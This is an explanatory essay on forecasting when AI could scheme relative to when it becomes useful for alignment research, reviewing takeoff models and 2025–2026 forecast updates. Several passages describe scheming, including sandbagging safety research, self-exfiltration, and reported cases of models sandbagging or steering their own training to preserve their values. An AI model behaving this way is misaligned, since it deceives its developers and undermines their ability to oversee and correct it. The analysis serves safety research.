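# Adding a scheming threshold to AI takeoff models, and the time intervals that result

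## What are the two dates, and what is the interval between them?

Forecasters build quantitative models of how fast AI will improve as it takes over the work of improving itself. These models give dates for capabilities, such as the year in which AI can do all the coding or all the research at an AI company. Other researchers study scheming, in which an AI hides misaligned aims from its developers, for example by behaving well in training, in order to gain power later. Both subjects bear on whether AI will be able to do much of the research on its own safety before it can scheme, and if so, how long that period will last.

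The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why the length of the interval matters in an essay on automating alignment research, the research that aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Working out how to build superintelligence safely may take a huge amount of labour, and people may have to do it very fast if AI is speeding up AI development. Human researchers are slow and scarce, so Carlsmith's intermediate goal is AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. If such AI exists for three years before any AI schemes, developers can put an enormous amount of its labour into safety, far more than they could in three weeks.

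### Takeoff, effective compute and milestones

Takeoff is, roughly, the period in which AI goes from doing some of the work of human experts to doing all of it, or far more. Forecasters define its start and end differently. In a report for Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, Tom Davidson measured it from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by their economic value in 2020) to when it could automate 100%. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from an organisation that measures AI capabilities, starts takeoff later, once AI can do AI research better than people, and uses "timelines" for the time until then. Two forecasters who both predict a two-year takeoff may therefore disagree quite a lot.

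Takeoff models often measure AI capability by effective compute, which is the amount of computation used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a developer trains with ten times as much computation as last year, and its algorithms need a third as much computation for the same result, effective compute has grown thirtyfold, or by about 1.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten). Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute (4 OOMs more) as AI able to do a fifth of them.

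The scale is less reliable than it looks. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) point out in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that "the same result" presupposes some test of capability, and they increasingly doubt that a single number for training compute determines what an AI can do. This is a bigger worry for scheming than for coding, because an AI's place on the scale comes from its performance on tests, and its inclination to scheme may not rise with that performance.

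A milestone is a level of capability that a forecaster has described precisely enough to date. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has a ladder of them, whose main rungs are:

- Automated Coder (AC): AI that can replace an AI company's whole coding staff.
- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): AI that can fully automate AI software research and development. At this point, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.
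- Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- Artificial superintelligence (ASI): AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the lead of the best humans over the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

All of these describe what AI can do, and leave open what it would do given the chance.

### Being able to scheme, and scheming

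Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) describes a scheming AI as one that "covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend". This covertness undermines the research it does. Carlsmith compares the problem to reviewing an employee's work. A manager who suspects that the employee wants the company to fail has to check the work quite differently from one who suspects carelessness or too much eagerness for a good review. A scheming AI could slip errors into safety research, hold back good research that it is capable of doing (known as sandbagging), or copy itself out of its developer's control.

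AI evaluators distinguish what a system can do (capability) from what it tends to do (propensity), as in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026). *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction in 400 test scenarios for scheming. Its propensity tests give an AI an ordinary task, with no hidden long-term goal and no hints, to see whether it schemes anyway. Its capability tests supply a goal or hints to see whether the AI can carry out the scheme.

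An AI can be capable of scheming but have little propensity to do it. In March 2026, Jannes Elstner and co-authors reported on AI agents they had placed in four realistic settings, each with opportunities to scheme. The baseline rate of scheming was near zero, except for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which had a rate of 3% in one setting. Yet adding prompt snippets designed to encourage agency and goal-directedness could raise the rates to high levels, so the agents were capable of scheming, at least in a test.

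A forecaster who adds a scheming threshold to a takeoff model has to say whether it marks capability or propensity. A capability threshold is the level at which AI could scheme successfully if it tried. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) offers tests for roughly this ability. An AI that fails them is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming, whatever its aims. A propensity threshold is the level at which AI actually starts to scheme. Successful scheming cannot begin before AI is capable of it, and may begin years later or never. (An AI can also scheme badly, in which case its developers have a fair chance of noticing.) Using the capability date is the cautious choice, because it will tend to make the estimated safe interval shorter than the real one.

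Even "actually schemes" has two readings. Redwood Research's *Training-time schemers vs behavioral schemers* distinguishes AIs that game their training in order to gain power later from AIs that at some point take substantial action to gain long-term power over their developers. The essay's tentative guess is that about 60% of training-time schemers never take such action, and that about 50% of the AIs that do were not scheming in training. If 20 out of 100 AI systems scheme in training, these percentages imply that 8 of the 20 go on to act, and that another 8 systems act without having schemed in training. So 28 systems are schemers on at least one reading, but only 8 are on both. The essay recommends the behavioural reading in most contexts, because the damage comes from action.

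Whether AI has already crossed the scheming threshold depends on how the threshold is worded. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) lists "sparks of scheming" in recent AIs, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sandbagging safety research and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 trying to steer its own training to preserve its values. N8 Programs judges that these fall short of scheming proper because they are too loosely integrated or not insidious enough. A forecaster with a loose threshold would say that AI has already crossed it, while one with a strict threshold would put the date in the future.

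### The usefulness date, the scheming date and W

Let U, the usefulness date, be the date on which AI first reaches a stated level of usefulness for research. Let S, the scheming date, be the date on which AI first crosses a stated scheming threshold; it may never come. The interval between them is

W = S − U

U needs as much care as S. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes empirical alignment research (designing and running experiments), conceptual research on what alignment consists of, and the direct work of making a particular system more aligned. Empirical research uses much the same skills as research on making AI more capable, so the two should be automated at around the same time. Conceptual research is harder to automate because progress is hard to verify.

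By a modest standard, U has passed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), automated researchers devised training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The best of these methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours on the same benchmarks. But these problems had a public score to optimise, so success on them is weak evidence about conceptual work. Broader evidence comes from *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026), which reports that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. If S were 2030, the interval would be four years with U in 2026, but one year if U required AI that can do conceptual research and that arrived in, say, 2029.

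The two dates also have to be based on the same assumptions. For instance, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead forecast their milestones assuming that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. Subtracting such a U from an S that allows for a slowdown would not give the correct interval for either scenario.

Suppose, for illustration, that U falls in March 2028 and S in March 2030, so that W is 24 months. Developers then have useful research AI without scheming for two years. Carlsmith finds this order plausible, at least if highly capable AI comes soon, because the first AIs able to do top-level research would then resemble the models of 2025, which he thought quite unlikely to be scheming. It is also unclear whether research in a field such as interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models) requires the long-term goals and awareness of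 its own situation that an AI needs in order to scheme. Developers can still use safe research AI after W ends, because they can go back to an older AI if they notice that the newest one is scheming.

Now let U be June 2028 and S July 2028. W is one month, so close to zero that a slightly different definition of either threshold could change its sign. Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that because AI's abilities are so uneven, there will be no clear gap in time between AI that can do expert-level AI research on its own and powerful AI agents at work throughout the economy. This argument concerns deployment and does not directly address scheming, but if scheming becomes feasible once agents have wide access and long tasks, there would be no clear gap between U and S either.

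If U is January 2029 and S is April 2028, W is minus nine months, meaning that scheming comes first. This would happen if AI became good at deceiving its developers before it became good at research. Carlsmith also describes, without endorsing, a view called "if science then scheming", on which any AI that does serious science at the level of top humans is a schemer by default. On that view, S could be no later than the date of top-level research, so W could be at most zero. AI research could still be useful if W is negative. Developers might detect the scheming and train it away, or they might extract useful work from schemers under strict checks. Carlsmith calls the second option scary and would want it to be temporary, but he is more hopeful about it for empirical work, where people can check the results.

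### Why two medians are not enough

Nobody knows U or S, so a forecaster gives each a probability distribution. It is tempting to take the median of each, 2028 for U and 2030 for S, perhaps, and to conclude that W is about two years. A small example shows what goes wrong. Suppose U is equally likely to be 2027, 2028 or 2034, and S is equally likely to be 2028, 2030 or 2035. The medians are indeed 2028 and 2030. W, in years, is then:

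| | S = 2028 | S = 2030 | S = 2035 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| U = 2027 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| U = 2028 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| U = 2034 | −6 | −4 | 1 |

If the two dates are independent, all nine cells are equally likely. The median of W is then one year, half the difference between the medians of U and S. W is negative, meaning scheming comes first, in two of the nine cells, a probability of about 22%. If instead an early U always goes with an early S and a late U with a late S, only the cells on the diagonal from top left to bottom right are possible. W is then always one or two years, so scheming never comes first, even though the distributions of U and S are the same as before.

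Real forecasts of AI dates are more lopsided than this. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project put the 10th percentile for full automation of coding in mid-2027, the median in mid-2032 and the 90th percentile in 2085, so the 10th percentile was five years before the median and the 90th was more than fifty years after it. Lifland's dates have since moved much earlier. According to the AI Futures Project, the tail is long partly because growth in computing power and human labour is projected to slow over time, which spreads the late outcomes over many years. With distributions of that shape, the median of the difference between two dates generally doesn't equal the difference between their medians. S may also have no median date. If a forecaster gives AI a 40% chance of ever crossing the scheming threshold, there is no year by which it is more likely than not to have done so.

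Forecasters usually handle this with Monte Carlo simulation, running a model many times with uncertain inputs drawn at random and looking at the spread of the results. In Brendan Halstead's adjustments to the AI Futures Model, for example, each run gets a maximum takeoff length picked at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit, and a quarter of the runs also get a minimum of six months. Once the model includes a scheming threshold, each run produces a U and an S, and the forecaster subtracts U from S within that run before averaging anything. If S came before U in 1,500 of 10,000 runs, the estimated probability of a negative interval would be 15%. Runs in which scheming never arrives have no finite W, so the forecaster counts them separately. Subtracting within each run also preserves any link between the dates. For example, unusually fast algorithmic progress may bring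 both U and S forward in the same run, and W then reflects both changes.

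## How do takeoff models arrive at their milestone dates?

Each run of a simulation like Halstead's ends in a set of milestone dates, any of which can serve as U. Two families of takeoff model produce such dates. Compute-centric models start from an estimate of how much computation full automation would take. Models of automated research start from what AI can already do for AI researchers, and extrapolate. Both contain the same loop, in which better AI does more of the research and the extra research makes AI better still. (Neither contains anything about what the AI wants.)

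### Starting from a compute requirement

One way to predict when AI will reach human level is to compare computers with the brain. The AI Futures Project traces this method back to Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated the brain's operations per second and predicted human-level AI by 2010. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report estimated how much computation it would take to train the human brain, allowed for better algorithms, and produced a median forecast of 2050.

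Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model of 2023 took over this kind of requirement and added the effect of AI on its own development. GATE, a later model from the research group Epoch AI, does the same. In outline, they work like this:

1. The forecaster chooses the effective compute at which AI could do 100% of the tasks in AI software and hardware research, and how far below that point it could do 20% of them.
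2. The position of the best current AI on this scale gives the share of tasks that AI can do now.
3. That share, together with the computation available for running AI workers and for experiments, gives the total research input.
4. A growth equation converts research input into more efficient software.
5. Software efficiency times training compute gives the effective compute of the next AI, and the calculation returns to step 2.

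The gap in step 1 largely determines how long takeoff lasts. Suppose software becomes five times as efficient each year and training compute grows by a factor of 2.6, so effective compute grows thirteenfold a year. Crossing Davidson's gap of 4 OOMs then takes about 3.6 years without help from AI. If AI's help doubles the average pace, it takes 1.8 years. At that doubled pace, a gap of 2 OOMs takes less than a year.

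With Davidson's own settings, the Full Takeoff Model gave 2040 as the date for AI that can do almost everything. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected, and according to the AI Futures Project, the same model with newer data gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. New inputs alone therefore moved its date about a decade earlier. GATE gives 2034 with its median parameters.

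GATE also tracks the wider economy, where AI's effects feed back into AI progress. Both models continue past full automation, but their authors don't claim that they handle that period well, which limits their use for dating later milestones.

### The growth equation

A February 2026 research note from METR, which sets out a deliberately simple model of timelines (the years before takeoff, not takeoff itself), has a compact version of the equation in step 4. Write A for the efficiency of AI software and R for research input. Then

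dA/dt = R × A^(1 − β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software efficiency, which is R / A^β. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as researchers use up the easy ideas. If β is 0.5, software that is four times as efficient needs twice as much research for the same percentage improvement.

Economists call equations of this type semi-endogenous. Research inside the model produces growth, but the growth rate holds steady only if research input keeps growing. With β at 0.5 and research input doubling every year, software efficiency eventually quadruples every year. If research input then levels off, software still improves, but by a smaller percentage each year.

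Research input depends on labour and compute. In METR's version,

R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

where L is the number of human researchers, f is the fraction of research tasks that AI does, and C is compute. The exponents α and ζ give the returns to labour and to compute. Humans work only on the tasks that AI can't do. When AI does half the tasks, each remaining task therefore gets twice as many people. At 90% automation it gets ten times as many, and at 99% a hundred times. (This assumes that AI is fast enough never to hold up the humans, which METR does assume.)

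A hundredfold increase in labour increases research input by much less than a hundredfold, because experiments also need compute and because more people get in each other's way. METR's ranges imply that α, the exponent on labour, is between about 0.1 and 0.35. If α is 0.2, a hundredfold increase in labour multiplies research input by only 2.5. A good deal of confusion about "speedups" comes from mixing up labour and research input.

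When does growth accelerate of its own accord? Suppose AI does all the research, so that the workforce consists of AI systems, and suppose the stock of computer chips is fixed. Software that is twice as efficient then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Labour is proportional to A, research input grows as A^α, and the growth rate of software efficiency is proportional to

A^(α − β)

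If α is greater than β, each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the one before. Each doubling takes 71% as long as the last if α is 0.8 and β is 0.3, but 23% longer if α is 0.3 and β is 0.6. Forecasters often write the condition as r > 1, where r is α/β, roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research labour. Even when the condition fails, adding more chips can keep progress fast.

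### Coding, research taste and a software explosion

Davidson and Tom Houlden directly modelled a software intelligence explosion, in which AI gets faster and faster at improving itself without any additional compute. They estimated r mainly from how quickly developers have reduced the computation needed to reach a given level of AI performance. They then raised the estimate because better algorithms also make new capabilities possible with the same compute. They measure improvement in parallel workers, treating a better AI as equivalent to more researchers working side by side.

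The AI Futures Project thinks this is an unnatural unit. Its AI Futures Model separates coding from what it calls research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. Automated coding gets experiments written sooner, but once a company is running as many experiments as its compute allows, even faster coding helps little. Better taste gets more out of each experiment. Lifland's median estimate in August 2026 was that an experiment chosen by a top researcher is worth four times as much as one chosen by a median researcher, so AI that went from median to top taste would make the same chips four times as productive.

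The model has three stages, with the same formulas throughout.

The first stage, in which AI automates coding, ends with the Automated Coder. As of December 2025, the model for this stage started from METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Forecasters guess what time horizon would be enough to replace a coding staff, then extrapolate the trend to find when AI will reach it. The model then moves that date later because growth in compute and staff may slow down, and earlier because AI helps with research. The modellers also think that time horizons eventually grow faster than exponentially, since an AI that outperforms humans at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon.

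The second stage runs from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher, whose research taste matches the top human researcher's. This stage is short if automated coding speeds up research a lot, if AI already has good taste when the stage begins, or if taste improves a lot for a given amount of research.

In the third stage, AI improves itself without needing human researchers. The milestones are a superintelligent AI researcher, whose lead over the top human researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one, and then TED-AI and ASI. The AI Futures Project warns that its translation from skill at AI research to skill at everything else is very rough. If the usefulness date U is defined by AI research, it relies on the most detailed part of the model. Defining U by expert-level work in all fields makes it rely on that translation as well.

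Some simulated takeoffs from SAR to superintelligence last months, while others stall until more compute is available. Much of the difference comes from a ratio that the AI Futures Project calls b. It is the time AI's speedup of software research takes to double, divided by the time the previous doubling took, assuming that only taste improves. In December 2025, with Lifland's parameters, the median b was 1.2. It was below 1 in 38% of simulations and below 0.7 in 17%. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take about 17 months with b at 0.7, but 45 months with b at 1.2. Compute also grows during takeoff, so the slow case would take less than 45 months.

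Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, thought in December that this was the best existing model of an intelligence explosion, but he trusted its date for the Automated Coder more than its takeoff speed. Data support only some of its parameters, and the rest are intuitive guesses.

### A forecast from three numbers

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project preferred a different starting point, coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. It chose uplift because it thought people roughly agree on how much speedup an AI able to replace the whole coding staff would provide, but don't know what time horizon that AI would have. The full model uses uplift in a fairly complicated way, but a three-parameter version gives similar results and can be worked out on a pocket calculator.

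It assumes that (uplift − 1) grows exponentially. Subtracting 1 makes sense because an AI that contributes nothing has an uplift of 1x. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months for (uplift − 1), and an uplift of 20x at the Automated Coder milestone. So (uplift − 1) has to grow from 1 to 19. The number of doublings is

log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 4.25

and at five months each they take about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder around May 2028.

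It's worth varying the inputs one at a time:

| Inputs | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift 4x | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift 1.04x | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Automated Coder at 32x | 25 | September 2028 |

The final threshold has little effect on the milestone date. Raising it from 20x to 32x (the full model's median) delays the milestone by less than four months, because the calculation depends on the threshold's logarithm. Present uplift matters more, and estimates of it differ widely. The 4x estimate is the geometric mean from a survey of Anthropic employees in April 2026. The 1.04x estimate is the low end of a METR study whose participants may have been unrepresentative, since people who expected AI to be useful were less likely to join a study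 that might make them work without it. Kokotajlo treats the 1.04x estimate as something like a lower bound.

Another estimate of uplift is based on the amount of code that Anthropic's staff merged per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) used this increase to estimate the uplift from coding agents to research as a whole, of which coding is only a part, and got more than 2x with every standard economic model he tried. His result depends on the big assumption that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

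The doubling time is also uncertain. In Anthropic's surveys, coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. That takes (uplift − 1) from 0.25 to 3, a doubling time of about two months. The AI Futures Project lengthens this to 3.5 months because one of the models involved, Mythos Preview, was well above Anthropic's long-term trend. Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but this distorts the doubling time only if they overestimate by a growing proportion. Kokotajlo raised the figure to five months in deference to colleagues who thought the growth was slower.

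The simple version leaves out changes in how fast compute grows and the speedup in progress as AI takes over the last coding tasks. Kokotajlo found it striking that separate extrapolations from uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave nearly the same date. The modellers concede that they may have chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing. The agreement is therefore probably weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be.

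### How the forecasts moved, December 2025 to November 2026

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of an intelligence explosion. The project's December 2025 model projected slower progress. With median parameters, the old model reached a superhuman coder (a somewhat stronger milestone than the Automated Coder) in January 2027, and the new one in December 2031. Almost none of this delay reflected new information about AI. About two of the five years came from a smaller estimated speedup from partly automated research. The old model had in effect left out β, so a permanent doubling of research input permanently doubled the growth rate of software efficiency. It also had a bug in how it estimated the speedup from AI short of the milestone. Slower projected growth in compute and staff, the treatment of experiment compute as a separate input, and revised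 parameters each added about a year.

Since then, every update has moved the dates earlier.

| Update | Automated Coder | Later milestones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland early to mid 2032 | Lifland: 60% chance that ASI follows AC within three years |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo mid 2028, Lifland mid 2030 | TED-AI medians about 1.5 years earlier |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier; Halstead 60% by January 2030 | Kokotajlo: 50% chance of SAR before 2029 |
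| November 2026 | No later than SAR | SAR likely in 2027; 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 |

The April change came mainly from faster progress in coding. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of the doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new doubling time.

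In August the modellers made many changes, but their milestone dates moved little. They added the uplift and revenue methods and began to account for the training run that a company needs before it can benefit from improved software. Including this run made very fast takeoffs less likely.

The modellers moved their dates in November for several reasons, the biggest of which was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR investigated for 11 weeks, with access to Anthropic's internal data, unreleased models and staff. It measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the passage quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed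 up its own development?*. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Its broader estimate is that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before, though it thinks anything from 1.3 to 3 times is possible.

METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's own reservations: the 80% is very uncertain, the index covers tasks that are easy to check and so may exaggerate real improvement, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. The estimate could also be too low for the months ahead if AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the investigation and has little confidence in that finding.

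Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up research. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, he defended the redactions by saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

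Lifland and colleagues take METR's report to imply that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it was historically. (Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 gives 1.72.) Speeding up progress that much requires far more than a 1.7-fold gain in what employees get done. Suppose, in METR's February model, that AI multiplied research labour by 12, the average that users of Anthropic's best internal model reported for their own productivity. With α at 0.3, research input would go up 2.1-fold. Software accounts for a little over 60% of the growth in effective compute at the rates in that model, and compute growth doesn't change, so overall progress would be about 1.7 times as fast. The match is partly luck, since the result ranges from 1.2 to 1.9 across the model's range for α. METR also considers the employees' self-reports very weak evidence.

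The AI Futures Model had not prepared its makers for this. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version, with Kokotajlo's parameters, gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speedup from AI by November. Lifland and colleagues responded with several new estimates for the arrival of SAR:

- A linear extrapolation of research taste gives July or September 2027, depending on how it treats uncertainty in the parameters.
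- Employees' own reports of uplift, extrapolated exponentially, give mid 2028.
- A chart from Anthropic of how much of its research is automated, and to what degree, gives late 2027.
- A trend in the uplift that comes with each additional ECI point gives July or December 2027, depending on how much AI was helping a year ago.
- The existing model, keeping only the runs that have a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026, gives a median of February 2027. If the runs must also have had a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the date is later.

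Only the last of these accounts for AI's growing effect on the pace of research, so it can be used to forecast what happens after SAR. However, it keeps only the runs that match the present, and those rely on combinations of parameters that the modellers considered very unlikely in August. If those combinations are right, the filtered forecast is good. But if the equations are wrong, the runs may match the present for the wrong reasons, and there is no particular reason to trust their predictions for 2027. Lifland and colleagues investigated why the model failed but reached no strong conclusion.

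The five estimates are also less independent than they appear, because they rely heavily on one company's benchmark scores, staff and internal charts. Still, the linear extrapolation of taste reaches SAR in 2027 at the recent pace of progress, without any further speedup from automation.

Everyone who wrote the November update now thinks SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Lifland's median had been about 2030. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He thinks the update was overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this sort of acceleration for months. Not everyone had believed them. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential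 RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, whose private estimates Kokotajlo had drawn on in August, expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### One parameter, two decades

In a February note, METR found that changing a single parameter of the AI Futures Model could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The parameter, called the "doubling difficulty growth factor", determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder to achieve than the last.

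The milestone date depends heavily on whether each doubling of AI's time horizon takes more or less time than the one before. Suppose AI needs 12 more doublings and the next one takes five months. If they all take equally long, AI reaches the milestone in five years. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, it needs only three years, and if each takes 10% more, it needs almost nine. These cases are hard to tell apart in today's data because they look almost the same over one or two doublings. In December, Kokotajlo reported that replacing the faster-than-exponential trend with a plain exponential, with all other parameters unchanged, delayed the Automated Coder milestone by five years, to 2034.

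METR's alternative has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and doesn't use time horizons. As effective compute grows, AI does a larger fraction of research tasks, following an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% without reaching it. The main uncertainty is how steep the curve is. Going from 50% to 99% automation takes about 1,000 times as much effective compute at the steep end of METR's range, about 100,000 times as much with a middle value, and over 200 million times as much at the shallow end.

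If the steepness of the automation curve takes its middle value and AI did half the tasks in January 2026, the top of METR's range, then at thirteenfold growth a year, 99% automation would come about four and a half years later, in mid 2030. The full simulation gives a median in 2032, because AI may have been doing less than half the tasks in January 2026 and because growth in compute and staff slows after 2029. Apart from the steepness of the curve, β delays the date most.

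This model is deliberately conservative. It doesn't model research taste separately, and software progress alone can't cause an explosion, because no combination of values in METR's ranges makes the returns to automated labour outweigh β. It still projects a 300-fold to 3,000-fold increase in research output by 2035. METR therefore concluded that the AI Futures Model's broad findings hold in a simpler model, though its exact date for the Automated Coder does not deserve much trust. Neither model's treatment of automation can be checked against the past, because AI did too little of the research before 2025.

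The modellers largely accepted the criticism of time horizons. Their August update lists disagreement about faster-than-exponential growth among the "huge weaknesses" of the old method, and this is one of the reasons they switched to relying mainly on uplift. If a forecaster borrows a U from before August, much of its spread may come from one poorly defined parameter.

### Benchmarks and real work

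In November 2026 the writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the forecasts with data on how AI performs inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, AI completes tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, where the figure includes Naam's allowance for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Time horizons inferred from ECI scores are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure. The original *AI 2027* scenario is off by a factor of more than 100.

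Some gap between benchmarks and real work was to be expected. METR measures task length by the time a generally skilled programmer needs, and an expert in the particular area might be up to ten times as fast. Naam acknowledges that the *AI 2027* team had warned of such a gap. A constant gap would only delay the milestones. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which is a delay of 20 months if the time horizon doubles every four months.

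Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing. From June to October, OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly than in either the *AI 2027* scenario or an extrapolation of METR's chart. This is only four months of data from one company, but if the trend continues, the forecasts have the wrong growth rate, and pushing their dates back by a fixed amount won't correct them.

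Switching to uplift partly addresses this. A researcher who gives an AI a hundred 15-minute jobs a day may get an enormous amount done, even if the AI would fail at any job lasting a week. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI still contributes mainly as an assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. Short real-world time horizons are therefore compatible with a large speedup today. They are harder to reconcile with a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) next year, because a SAR has to do the whole job without people to divide it up and catch mistakes. The uplift method assumes that a rising speedup ends in full replacement, and Naam's data give reason to doubt that this last stage will go as smoothly as the earlier ones.

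Naam also disputes how much of Anthropic's acceleration comes from AI. He says much of the publicly visible acceleration was Anthropic catching up with its competitors, and he cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. This doesn't flatly contradict METR, which ruled out faster growth in training compute, because spending also pays for staff, data and experiments. But the forecasts are sensitive to AI's share of the acceleration. If that share is 40% instead of 80%, the speedup due to AI is about 1.4-fold, not 1.7-fold, and Lifland and colleagues would have kept the wrong runs to get February 2027.

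## Do takeoff models contain anything about misalignment?

The models that produce these dates don't represent whether an AI is aligned, whether it schemes, how well people oversee it, or whether it sabotages research. They forecast how much research AI can do, and in effect every AI in them works as well as it can. A model from the research group EleutherAI is an exception because it treats misalignment as a gradual process.

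### Variables and outputs

Davidson has written a summary of the Full Takeoff Model, and its code is public in Epoch AI's repository, *Full Takeoff Model*. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) lists all of its model's state variables, the quantities the model carries forward from one time step to the next. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives complete equations. In *Pseudocode for the model*, an earlier design by AI Futures forecasters, research teams choose from a pool of 10,000 simulated experiments.

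| Model | Main variables | Main outputs | Documentation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full Takeoff Model | Software efficiency, computation per dollar, spending on training, share of tasks automated | Dates of 20% and 100% automation, GDP | Summary and limitations from Open Philanthropy; instructions for running the code from Epoch AI |
| GATE | Labour, capital, stock of computing hardware, hardware efficiency, software efficiency, largest training run, total effective compute | Share of tasks automated, world output, consumption, investment | Variables, outputs and limitations in *GATE* |
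| Early AI Futures design | Effective compute, length and value of each experiment, research taste | Growth of effective compute | *Pseudocode for the model* |
| AI Futures Model | Compute, human labour, coding automation, research taste, software efficiency | Dates from the Automated Coder to superintelligence | December 2025 description by the AI Futures Project |
| METR's model | Software efficiency, share of tasks automated, human labour, compute | Date of 99% automation, research output | Equations, parameters and limitations from METR |

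None of these variables or outputs represents alignment, scheming, oversight or sabotage, although a few terms sound related. In the early AI Futures design, the "experiment monitoring" variable measures how efficiently a team watches a running experiment, and it affects only how long the experiment takes. Erdil and colleagues list strategic behaviour among the things GATE leaves out, but they mean the behaviour of competing AI companies. GATE's optional setting for uncertainty about AI covers only how many tasks AI will be able to do.

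### What the modellers set aside

Davidson's 2023 summary for Open Philanthropy lists milestones that his framework can't predict, including AI that has situational awareness, AI that is superhuman at deception, and AI that would kill everyone if it weren't aligned. He added that these are plausibly correlated with things the framework can predict, such as the share of research that AI can automate. He also thought that AI able to do all cognitive tasks, the framework's endpoint, could very likely disempower humanity if it wanted to, but this is his own judgement and the framework doesn't calculate it.

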